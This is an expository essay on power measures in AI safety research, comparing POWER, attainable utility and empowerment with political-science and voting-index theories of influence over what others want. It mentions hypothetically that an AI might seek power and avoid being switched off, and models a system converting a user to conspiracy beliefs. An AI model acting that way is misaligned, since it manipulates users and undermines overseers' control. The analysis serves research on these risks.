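# Why option-based power measures cannot register influence over other agents' goals

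## The setting and a running example

In AI safety research, a power measure is a formula that scores how much an agent could bring about from its current situation. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Researchers have long worried that a capable AI system might seek power even if its goal looks harmless, because most goals are easier to reach with more money, more access and nobody able to switch the system off. Proving or refuting this requires a definition of power.

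Option-based measures score an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can reach, or the range of goals it could achieve, whatever it wants. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs take power away because a person wearing them can pursue few. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the idea in terms of lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In its simplest version, position A confers at least as much power as position B if every lottery available to the agent at B is also available at A.

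Advertisers, preachers and parents have another kind of influence. They change what other people want, which neither definition mentions. Turner and colleagues add that they do not yet formally understand when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. To see how an option-based measure treats a change in someone else's goals, we need the mathematical model behind it and an example small enough to work by hand.

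### Markov decision processes

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent makes a series of choices and each choice affects the situation it faces next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It is a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

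The *state* is everything the model records about the world at one moment. For the robot, this is only its battery charge, which is either high or low. The *actions* are the agent's choices: the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when its battery is low, go and recharge. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state for every state and action. Searching on a high battery may leave it high or run it down to low. Searching on a low battery may run it flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step, here one point per can and minus three for a rescue. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

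The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The *optimal value*, v*, is the highest total that any policy offers. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. An agent gets the best total from a state by choosing the best action, collecting its reward, and acting optimally from the next state onward.

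Sutton and Barto leave the robot's numbers as letters. Suppose that searching brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one, that a search has an even chance of running the battery down a level, and that γ is 0.9. The best policy is then to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Recharging takes a step and earns nothing, so the low state is worth 0.9 times the high one, and the high state is worth h = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5h + 0.5 × 0.9h). The high state is therefore worth about 13.8 and the low state about 12.4. A robot that only waited would collect one can a step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

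Optimal value is the most the agent could get, given a goal. POWER, the measure of Turner and colleagues, averages optimal value over a range of possible goals. Attainable utility is the optimal value for one chosen goal. Empowerment doesn't use rewards and instead measures how much information the agent's actions could carry to its later observations.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include anything about the past that affects the future. This will matter once the model includes people, who remember things and change their minds. Sutton and Barto also allow parts of a state to be "entirely mental or subjective", such as being unsure where an object is, although the mind in their examples is the agent's own.

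### Belief, desire and goal

Philosophers usually divide attitudes such as hoping, fearing and expecting into two groups, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls belief-like and desire-like. To believe something is to take it to be so. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. Desire is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about.

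Belief and desire therefore produce action only in combination. Janet, who wants a mango, goes to the fridge if she believes that there is one in it and to the shop if she believes that there is not. She may also stay on the sofa, because the craving is weak and the shop is far, and she still has the desire. A *goal*, as the word is used below, is narrower: it is what a party's choices actually aim at, and in an MDP a reward function represents it. (Philosophers dispute whether desires, wishes, cravings and goals are at bottom one state of mind or several, and nothing below depends on the answer.)

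Suppose someone wants to stop Janet from getting a mango. They could buy the shop's whole stock, which changes what she can do. They could tell her, falsely, that the shop is closed, which changes what she believes, though she can still buy one and still wants to. Or they could put her off mangoes, which changes what she wants but leaves the shop's stock and opening hours as they were. Janet goes without a mango in each case, and an onlooker who sees only that she stayed at home cannot tell which of these happened.

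Formal models do not always keep these apart. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP with a variable for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next state of the world and the next cognitive state both depend on the current pair and on the AI system's action. In the paper's toy example, the system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural outlook. With his natural outlook, Bob would want the system never to show him such material, but once influenced he would want it always to. The world outside Bob's head has only one state, so nothing changes except him. The example therefore isolates influence over a mind,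 but becoming a conspiracy theorist surely involves new beliefs as well as new tastes, and a single variable cannot show how much of each.

### Where another agent sits in the model

One of the robot's options is to wait for someone to bring it a can. That person presumably has reasons for picking up cans, but Sutton and Barto's model represents the person only as the expected number of cans the robot receives while it waits. The MDP is the same whether the person is helpful or bored, as long as the delivery rate is the same.

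This follows from how Sutton and Barto separate an agent from its environment. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors. Another person is therefore part of the environment too, however open to suggestion they are.

The general recipe is short. Start from a model with two parties, in which the next state depends on the state s, the agent's action a and the person's action b. Write π(b | s, a) for the person's policy, the probability that he or she does b in that situation. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with the transitions

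p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where T gives the transitions of the two-party model and the sum runs over everything the person might do. What the person wants can affect these transitions only through π.

Researchers use this construction for different purposes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) uses it to turn a teamwork problem into a single-agent problem in which the other agents are "part of the environment". *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to a principal, who offers contracts, and an agent, who acts on them unobserved. Fixing either one's policy leaves the other with a standard MDP in which its counterpart is "implicit, embedded into transition and reward functions". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a version for any number of agents, in which fixing some agents' policies leaves an environment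 with fewer agents.

All of this requires the other party's policy to stay fixed. An MDP assumes that its transition probabilities do not change over time, so *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls the model adequate for environments with a single agent. The assumption fails if the other party is a person who learns, or if someone persuades that person partway through. The modeller can restore it by including whatever changes in the state, as Carroll and colleagues do with Bob's outlook. A part of the state that records what the person wants is a *desire variable*. Alternatively, the modeller can measure the agent's score with one fixed person, then measure it again with a different one. The running example starts with this simpler method.

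### The running example

An agent and a person face two final outcomes, X and Y. The person decides between them. The agent can only ask for one or the other.

The agent's rewards for X and Y are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An option-based measure ignores what the agent actually wants and averages over a weighted set of possible goals, called a *goal distribution*. The random draws supply this distribution and do not mean that the agent is undecided. Turner and colleagues use the same draws in their worked cases. All the possible goals here are *outcome-only goals*, meaning that they assign rewards only to X and Y and not to what the person wants.

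Only the final outcome counts, because X or Y, once reached, is permanent and gives its reward at every step, and the discount γ tends to 1. With γ at 0.99, the first three steps carry about 3 per cent of the total weight, and with γ at 0.999, about 0.3 per cent. In the limit, rewards received before the outcome is reached carry no weight, and the agent's average reward per step is the reward of that outcome.

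The person comes in three versions:

| The person | What the person wants | Outcome if the agent asks for X | Outcome if the agent asks for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Y | Y | Y |
| Converted | X | X | X |
| Obedient | To do as the agent asks | X | Y |

The independent person chooses Y whatever the agent does. The converted person used to be independent too, but the agent has changed them to want X. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos describes a similar group, a project team whose members may carry out your every order, sabotage you, or pursue their own goals. He likewise calculates one player's POWER while holding everyone else's strategy fixed.

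The transitions depend only on the two columns on the right. The column of wants is there to help the reader, and other stories would fit the same rows. The outcome would also be X on every request, as with the converted person, if the agent had locked the person out of Y or if the person falsely believed that Y was no longer on offer. Similarly, a person who obeys might do so out of devotion or fear.

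The score also depends on when it is taken. Each row describes the person as they are now. An agent that faces an independent person and can still choose whether to convert them is at an earlier point, with more branches ahead, and its score there may differ from its score after the conversion.

In a second version of the example, the person is a spectator. The agent, a coin or something else determines whether X or Y happens, and nothing the person does or feels affects the result. The person can approve or disapprove of the outcome, and the agent may be able to turn disapproval into approval. A full description of the final state now has four possibilities, since the person can approve or disapprove of either outcome, but a model that records only outcomes still has two.

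One might object that a spectator has no desires to change, if desires are dispositions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire discusses a similar case, in which someone wants a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. Defenders of the action-based theory can reply that this is a mere wish, or that the person has the disposition but never gets a chance to act on it. On the rival theory, which ties desire to pleasure, the spectator does have a desire, because one outcome would please them and the other would displease them. The philosopher Galen Strawson, who holds that theory, thinks that creatures that can feel but have no disposition to act are conceivable, and that they would have desires. Whether or not the spectator's attitude counts as a desire, the agent can change it, and the change cannot affect the outcome.

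For each of these changes in the person, we can ask whether it should count as power for the agent and whether it raises the agent's score. Obedience is the easy case, since getting what you ask for is close to what anyone means by power. Conversion is harder. An agent that can bring people round to its side has something that tyrants and advertisers spend heavily to get, yet the converted person takes no more notice of requests than the independent one did. The spectator case is also unclear. Every outcome is as it would have been, which suggests that nothing of consequence has happened, but an agent that can make people content with whatever happens to them seems to have a great deal of power over them.

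## Power over what others want in political and voting theory

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether changing what people want is a form of power. They mostly study power over other people, whereas option-based measures score an agent's power to bring things about. The two kinds of power overlap because agents often bring things about by getting other people to do them. They differ when an agent changes someone's mind and nothing else.

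### Power as a difference in probabilities

The modern debate starts from *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 article by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl proposes that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other person to do something that person would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route does have power over the drivers.

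Dahl turns this into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that the respondent does x if the actor does w, and p₂ the probability that the respondent does x if the actor does not do w. The amount of power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's student Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves that chance unchanged, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

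Each value of M applies to one means and one response. Dahl doubts that anyone can combine these values into a single scale, since there is no obvious way to weigh his power to make ten students sit an exam against the police's power over parked cars. Option-based measures have a single scale because they value every response through the agent's possible goals, so a response that is irrelevant to all of those goals has no value.

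In the running example, suppose the response is choosing X and the means is asking for X rather than Y. M is then 1 for the obedient person and 0 for the independent and converted people. But if the means is the conversion itself, M is 1 for the converted person, who would otherwise have chosen Y. Dahl's measure can therefore register conversion, provided the observer picks the right means and knows what the person would have done without it. It can also register the agent's effect on the spectator if approving of something counts as doing something, though Dahl's own examples are all outward acts such as voting, driving and reading.

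Knowing what people would otherwise have done is hard even in a legislature. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how much more likely a bill was to pass when the senator voted for it than when he voted against it. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon", a senator who guesses the majority's view and votes with it, would top this ranking without influencing anyone. A "satellite" who always copied a powerful senator would rank as high as that senator. Finding out where senators stood before the vote would solve the problem, but Dahl thought that such records hardly existed.

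### Agendas and desires

Dahl later led a study of whose preferences won when New Haven made important decisions. Different groups won on different issues, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two faces of power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method finds power only in open disputes. A group can also manipulate values and procedures so that topics which threaten it never come up for public discussion. They called the results "nondecisions". *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that the term mixes up covert control by somebody with a general bias in the system that nobody need have arranged.

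In the running example, an agent controls the agenda if it keeps Y off the list of options. The person then ends up with X but still wants Y, which a researcher could learn by asking them in private. If the agent instead converts the person to wanting X, the researcher would find no such grievance.

The social theorist Steven Lukes made this case central in *Power*, first published in 1974. He calls Dahl's view one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional, and adds a third dimension, in which the powerful may shape what people perceive, believe and want, so that no conflict arises. Lukes regards this as perhaps the most effective form of power, partly because it is so hard to see. He does not require that anyone intend it, since people may defer to the powerful or censor themselves without prompting.

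According to *Lukes on power* (2010), Lukes left the original essay unchanged in the second edition of the book (2005), but added two chapters and paid much more attention to other writers such as James Scott and Michel Foucault. Lukes (2021) contains two further chapters, and the newest edition, Lukes (2026), has a new introduction on the state of the debate.

The third dimension of power combines the claim that some people can shape what others want with the claim that they can do so against the others' interests, by misleading them into supporting leaders and policies that harm them. The second claim needs a standard of interest separate from what people currently want, and that standard is the most disputed part of the theory. The first claim doesn't need it. For example, a good teacher changes what pupils want to read, and Dahl's M could register the change whether or not it was good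 for them.

### Ability, luck and the missing comparison

The philosopher Peter Morriss argued that power is an ability, and that theorists are wrong to equate it with its exercise. For example, a president who signs every bill still has the power to veto. Lukes wrote his 1974 book as if power existed only when exercised, but he accepted Morriss's point in the second edition.

Applied to desires, Morriss's point means that an agent's power depends on whether it could convert someone, not on whether it has. An agent that faces an independent person and knows how to convert them has this power before it says anything. After it has converted them, whether it still has the power depends on whether it could also turn them back.

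Keith Dowding, a political scientist, doubts that the third dimension always involves anybody's power. A group can benefit from what other people believe without having produced those beliefs. Dowding calls this systematic luck when the benefit comes from the group's position in society. People may also put up with a bad arrangement because none of them can change it alone, even though they would all prefer something else. Suppose the person in the running example comes to want X without being influenced. An agent that wants X now gets it by luck rather than power, but an onlooker who arrives late could easily think the agent had changed the person's mind.

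To tell these apart, we need to know what the person would otherwise have wanted, which is Dahl's p₂ applied to desires. A teacher could estimate this for Jones's holiday reading, for instance by leaving some similar students alone. For desires acquired over a lifetime of upbringing, we would have to compare people with differently raised versions of themselves, who never existed.

There are also rival explanations of why people don't protest. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and prison camps, argued that the victims of domination mostly pretend. They act out consent in public and voice their dissent among themselves. If he is right about a given case, then nobody has changed what those people want, and good private evidence could show it. Jon Elster's "adaptive preferences" are harder to rule out. These are desires that people have trimmed to fit what they think is feasible, as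 when somebody with no prospect of promotion stops wanting it. The loss of the desire is real, but it may have happened without anyone trying to bring it about. (The powerful can also encourage it, so Elster's explanation and Lukes's may both be true of the same person.)

A formal model removes part of this difficulty. A modeller who includes a desire variable can run the model with and without the agent's action and compare what the person wants at the end, which no field researcher can do. But the comparison is only as accurate as the model's account of how desires change, and the modeller still has to decide what the agent does when it does not act on the person.

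### From inclinations to votes

Voting theorists have an index that starts from the information Dahl lacked. Hoede and Bakker introduced it in 1982, and Rusinowska and de Swart (2007), in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, set it out and test it. Each of n voters has an *inclination*, yes or no, before anyone influences them. A list of everyone's inclinations is an inclination vector, i. The *influence function*, B, turns this list into the list of votes that people actually cast, Bi. A decision rule, gd, then turns the votes into +1 if the group decides yes and −1 if it decides no. The index for voter k is

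HB(k) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ gd(Bi)

where the sum runs over all the inclination vectors in which k leans towards yes. If every vector is equally likely, this is the share of cases in which the group decides as k was inclined, minus the share in which it decides the other way. Hoede and Bakker impose two conditions on B and gd. Reversing everybody's inclination must reverse the decision, which is why the formula can leave out the cases where k leans towards no. And extra inclinations towards yes must never turn a yes into a no.

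Suppose three voters decide by majority. Voter 2 always votes the way voter 1 is inclined to vote, and voter 3 votes independently. The last column below shows what the decision would be if voter 2 also voted independently.

| Inclinations of 1, 2, 3 | Votes of 1, 2, 3 | Decision | Decision without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes | yes |
| yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | yes | yes |
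| yes, no, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes | yes |
| yes, no, no | yes, yes, no | yes | no |
| no, yes, yes | no, no, yes | no | yes |
| no, yes, no | no, no, no | no | no |
| no, no, yes | no, no, yes | no | no |
| no, no, no | no, no, no | no | no |

Voter 1 leans towards yes in the first four rows, and the group decides yes in all of them, so HB(1) is 1. Voter 2 also leans towards yes in four rows, but the group decides yes in two and no in two, so HB(2) is 0. Voter 3 scores 0 by the same count. Without influence, each voter would score (3 − 1)/4, or 1/2. Rusinowska and de Swart note that the index then equals the absolute Banzhaf index, a standard measure of how often a single voter's switch would change the result.

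Voter 3 loses all power here even though nobody has influenced them, which seems right because voters 1 and 2 now form a permanent majority. In Rusinowska and de Swart's family example, the family acts only if both parents say yes, but the father always follows the mother's inclination. The mother scores 1 and the father 0, so she is a "hidden dictator" who would not be identified by an index based on votes alone.

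The index handles compliance well but has trouble with changed desires. Voter 2 in the table still has an inclination and votes against it when necessary. Suppose instead that voter 1 works on voter 2 before each vote until voter 2 shares voter 1's inclination. The scores then depend on when the modeller records inclinations. If the modeller records them before voter 1 does this, the scores are 1, 0 and 0 as above. If the modeller records them afterwards, everyone votes as they are inclined, B changes nothing, and the formula gives each voter 1/2. Hoede and Bakker took power over a voter to appear as a difference between the voter's inclination and vote, but in Lukes's third dimension there is no such difference.

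The index has a second problem, even with the inclinations recorded at the right time. The influence function appears in the formula only inside the group decision, so influence that never changes the decision cannot change the score. Yet Rusinowska and de Swart describe the index as concerned with influence over players rather than control of the outcome.

One of their own examples has this property. Five voters decide by majority, and voters 1, 3 and 4 influence voter 2. Under one rule, voter 2 votes with the majority of those three. Voters 1, 3 and 4 score 1/2 each, and the other two score 0. Under a second rule, voter 2's own inclination counts alongside those of the other three and breaks any tie. All five voters now score 3/8, the same as five independent voters would. Voter 2 is still influenced, and votes against their own inclination whenever voters 1, 3 and 4 all oppose it. But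 those three votes are already a majority, so voter 2's vote doesn't change the result. As with the spectator in the running example, others can influence voter 2 without affecting the outcome.

### Whose preferences may an index use?

The Hoede-Bakker index starts from voters' inclinations, whereas the older indices use only the voting rules. Critics faulted the older indices for ignoring preferences, because some coalitions are very unlikely given what their members want. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, defended the older approach. They argued that if power is a general ability to affect outcomes, it belongs to the game form, which specifies the available moves and the outcomes they lead to but not anyone's preferences. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that preferences help determine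 which outcomes can and do occur, so an analysis of power should include them.

The Hoede-Bakker index now has both preference-based and non-preference-based versions. In *On the not-preference-based Hoede-Bakker index*, Rusinowska replaces players' inclinations with the strategies open to them. If all combinations of strategies are equally probable, the index equals a player's success rate minus their failure rate.

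Braham and Holler's case for ignoring preferences holds up well when applied to the preferences of the person whose power we are measuring. Someone who can veto a law has that power whether they like the law or not, so an index that fell to zero whenever they liked it would be measuring something other than power.

The case is different for everyone else's preferences. In the running example, the agent asks and the person decides for all three versions of the person, so an index that uses only the game form would give the agent the same score with the obedient person as with the independent one. That seems wrong, since a general whose soldiers obey has more power than one whose soldiers don't. A defender of the game form could answer that obedience is a fact about the soldiers and may lapse tomorrow. But so may many other things that make people powerful, and I find Napel and Widgrén's view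 more convincing here.

### What the dispositional view takes over

Turner and colleagues take their definition of power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, from one side of this literature, which they call the dispositional view. They thereby adopt Morriss's point about exercise, because the POWER of a state depends on what the agent could do from there, including things it will never choose to do.

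They also leave out the agent's own preferences, as Braham and Holler do, and use the goal distribution in place of what the agent actually wants. But other people's preferences affect the score when they change what the agent can reach, as in the case of the obedient person and the independent one.

POWER omits Dahl's starting point, that power is a relation among people. Its formula has no term for a respondent, so it involves no comparison with what a respondent would otherwise have done or wanted. It also omits Lukes's distinctions. Whether the agent keeps Y off the agenda or makes the person stop wanting Y, the reachable outcome is X, so the score is the same. The score also doesn't depend on whether the change was in the person's interest.

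Heitzig and Potham (2026) make a similar selection for their measure of human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They cite the newest edition of Lukes's book for the idea that power involves the capability to attain goals, but they do not borrow the idea that made the book famous, the shaping of desires. Their measure covers all the goals people might have rather than the goals they do have, partly because actual goals change and are hard to identify. They leave for later work how one human can affect another's power or ability to attain goals.

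The dispositional view does not itself require this omission. An agent may be able to make somebody want X, and Morriss's argument applies to this ability as well as to any other. This ability goes unscored when all the goals in the distribution are outcome-only, because the agent cannot achieve any such goal just by changing what the person wants.

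## Three option-based measures: POWER, attainable utility and empowerment

Whether a power measure counts an agent's ability to change someone's mind depends on the measure's inputs. POWER and attainable utility are both built from optimal value, while empowerment uses no goals. We can calculate all three by hand for an agent that can reach only one or two final outcomes.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues begin with the futures open to an agent. If the agent starts in state s and follows some policy, its *visit distribution* gives the expected number of visits it makes to each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. An agent that stays in one state forever makes 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to it. F(s) is the set of all visit distributions that the agent's policies can produce from s.

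To find the value of a policy for a reward function R, multiply each state's discounted visits by its reward and add up the results. The optimal value v*(s, R) is the largest total that any member of F(s) gives. POWER is then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [ v*(s, R) − R(s) ]

where the average runs over the goal distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and collects that reward whatever it does, so the reward says nothing about control. The remaining rewards start at the next step, and their weights add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the score would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

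Suppose the agent can reach only one permanent outcome, which gives reward r at every step. The rewards after the present one add up to r · γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves r. Since r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is the mean of r, which is 1/2.

If the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes, it takes the one with the larger reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. Both draws are at most m with probability m², so the maximum has density 2m, and its mean is the integral of m · 2m from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. With n outcomes, POWER is n/(n + 1). A third outcome raises it to 3/4, but the hundredth adds only about 0.0001.

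An outcome adds less to POWER if the agent can reach it but not keep it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state that it must leave at once. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent does best by alternating between the two. POWER in this example is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

All these figures depend on the goal distribution. Independent uniform draws favour no outcome, but the definition allows any distribution with bounded rewards. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

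POWER also assumes that the agent knows its best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example there are five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniform draws, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that can find the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6. The difference matters for persuasion because there may be some sequence of words that would convert almost anybody, and the original formula treats the agent as able to say it even if the agent doesn't know the words.

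### Attainable utility

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses *attainable utility* as another name for v*(s, R), the optimal value of a single goal R. A designer can also choose a finite set of auxiliary goals and describe each state by its attainable utility for each goal. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises actions that change these utilities. The penalty compares actions, so it uses Q(s, a; R), the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing R as well as possible. This is the expression inside the square brackets of the Bellman equation.

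Suppose one auxiliary goal assigns reward 1 to X and 0 to everything else, and another does the same for Y. If we scale the values as in POWER, an agent that can reach only X has the list (1, 0), an agent that can reach only Y has (0, 1), and an agent that can reach either has (1, 1). The list shows which outcome the agent can reach, whereas POWER with uniform draws is 1/2 for both of the first two agents.

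POWER is the average of these scaled attainable utilities over the goal distribution, so averaging them over randomly drawn goals estimates POWER. Turner's experiments in small grid worlds use 30 random auxiliary goals by default. For an agent with two outcomes, the mean over 30 such goals has a standard error of about 0.04 around the true value of 2/3. POWER and attainable utility therefore differ mainly in who picks the goals. If a designer who cares about vases includes a goal about them, the attainable utilities will reflect anything that affects vases.

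### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, attribute this to a general preference for being prepared. Empowerment is meant to measure that preparedness without reference to any task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, treating an agent's actions as messages sent through the world and its later sensor readings as the messages received.

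The *entropy* of a reading, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), is the uncertainty about it in bits before it arrives. A certain reading has 0 bits of entropy and a fair coin toss has 1. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows which actions the agent took. The difference between the two is the information that the actions carry to the sensor. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take:

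E = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. The distribution p(a) describes how the agent would act if it wanted to send as much information as possible, which may differ from how it actually acts. Each a can also stand for a sequence of n actions, which most studies assume the agent fixes in advance.

If each action determines the sensor reading, H(S | A) is zero. The agent then sends the most information by making every reading equally likely, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of readings it can produce, which is 0 bits for one reading and 1 bit for two. For example, an agent in a grid maze might sense its location and be able to move in four directions or stay put. Its one-step empowerment is then log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits in the open and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits in a corner.

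Empowerment is less obvious to calculate when the outcome is partly random. Suppose the person in the running example normally chooses Y but agrees to half of all requests for X. The agent sends the most information by asking for X 40% of the time. The person then chooses X 20% of the time, so their choice has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Each request for X leaves one bit of uncertainty about what the person will do, which comes to 0.4 bits on average. Empowerment is the difference, 0.32 bits.

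#### The sensor decides what can count

Empowerment counts sensor readings, so an agent that decides between X and Y but can't tell which one happened has 0 bits of empowerment, though its POWER would still be 2/3. Salge and colleagues intend this result, because they want a single measure of both an agent's control and its ability to perceive that control.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines the sensor as a matrix C that selects parts of the full state x, so that the agent reads y = Cx. The modeller may leave out anything they consider irrelevant. In the spectator version of the running example, suppose the agent cannot affect the outcome but can choose whether to turn the spectator's disapproval into approval. The same agent, with the same spectator, then has 0 bits of empowerment if the sensor reads only the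 outcome and 1 bit if it reads the spectator's attitude.

The modeller also has to choose n, the number of steps before the reading. Turner and colleagues object to this choice and give an example in which empowerment has one value when n is odd and another when n is even. They also describe two positions that have the same empowerment for every n, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER rates that position higher. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment might handle such cases if it measured information about the whole path rather than a single reading.

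### An order on sets of futures

POWER and attainable utility depend on the set of futures the agent can bring about, and so does empowerment if we describe each future by the sensor readings it produces. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this set to define power as a dominance order rather than a number. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set of futures contains the other's or, equivalently, if it offers at least as high an optimal value for every possible goal.

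If the first position's set of futures contains the second's, its optimal value is at least as high for every goal, because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. For the other direction, suppose that the first position's set lacks some future f that the second position offers. Oberman's sets are closed and convex, because an agent can randomise between policies, so some flat boundary has f on one side and the whole of the first set on the other. The slope of that boundary gives a number to each state and action. These numbers define a goal for which f scores higher than everything the first position offers, so the second position has the higher optimal value. The order on sets of lotteries in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* has the same form.

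Complete histories cause a technical problem, since a future that begins in one state cannot begin in another, and the order would rarely rank two different states. Oberman mostly avoids this by comparing the same state under different conditions. In the running example only the final outcome counts, so it is enough to compare the chances of X that the agent can arrange:

| The person | Chances of X the agent can arrange | Attainable utility for X | Attainable utility for Y | POWER | Empowerment |
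|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Converted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Grants half of requests for X, otherwise chooses Y | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/12 | 0.32 bits |
| Obedient | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 bit |

The obedient person gives the agent a set that contains all the others, and the person who grants half of requests gives it a set that contains the independent person's. But the order doesn't rank the independent and converted people, because an agent that wants X does better with the converted person and an agent that wants Y does better with the independent one.

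Oberman calls a measure a *scalarisation* of the order if it assigns a number to each set of futures and never gives a larger set a lower number. Two scalarisations can rank a pair in opposite ways only if the order leaves that pair unranked. In the table, attainable utility for X ranks the converted person above the independent one, attainable utility for Y does the reverse, and POWER and empowerment score the two equally. The scores don't depend on how the agent gets its futures. A contrarian who always does the opposite of what the agent asks would score the same as the obedient person, since the agent could ask for Y whenever it wanted X.

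Oberman studies an AI system that can only give advice. He writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and lets it grow as the person comes to rely on the system. In the running example, the person would otherwise choose Y, and the agent can set the chance of X anywhere from 0 to ε. Raising ε always enlarges this set, so no scalarisation can fall, and POWER is 1/2 + ε/6. This result requires that the agent can also recommend what the person would have done anyway. If it can recommend only one option but wants the person to take the other, which they would have taken if left alone, greater compliance hurts the agent.

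*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. Any measure that gives every position a number must therefore base some of its rankings on the modeller's choices: the goal distribution in POWER, the few auxiliary goals in attainable utility, or the sensor and horizon in empowerment.

### What goals add to a measure

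An agent that can do nothing has 0 bits of empowerment, but its POWER is 1/2 when rewards are drawn uniformly. Oberman objects that POWER mixes control with luck, because a state that gives high reward regardless of what the agent does has high POWER.

The problem gets worse if the goal distribution favours one outcome. Suppose every goal assigns zero reward to Y and a uniformly random reward to X. POWER is then 1/2 with the obedient person and 0 with the independent one. It is also 1/2 with the converted person, even though that person ignores the agent's requests. Dowding would call this luck, at least if the agent had no part in the conversion. Empowerment is 1 bit with the obedient person and 0 with the other two.

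One remedy is to subtract the average value of a fixed policy, such as always asking for Y. With the original uniform draws, the obedient person then scores 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 and the independent and converted people score 0. The modeller has to defend the choice of fixed policy, which is also a problem with Dahl's measure.

Empowerment has the opposite weakness, because it ignores what is at stake in a choice. A choice between X and Y counts as one bit whether it concerns the colour of a door or who lives and who dies. POWER also ignores the stakes when rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, but a modeller can put larger rewards into the goal distribution where the stakes are higher. Oberman wants to measure how much a person loses by relying on an adviser, and he rejects empowerment for this purpose because a number of bits does not measure what that person can still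 achieve by their own standards.

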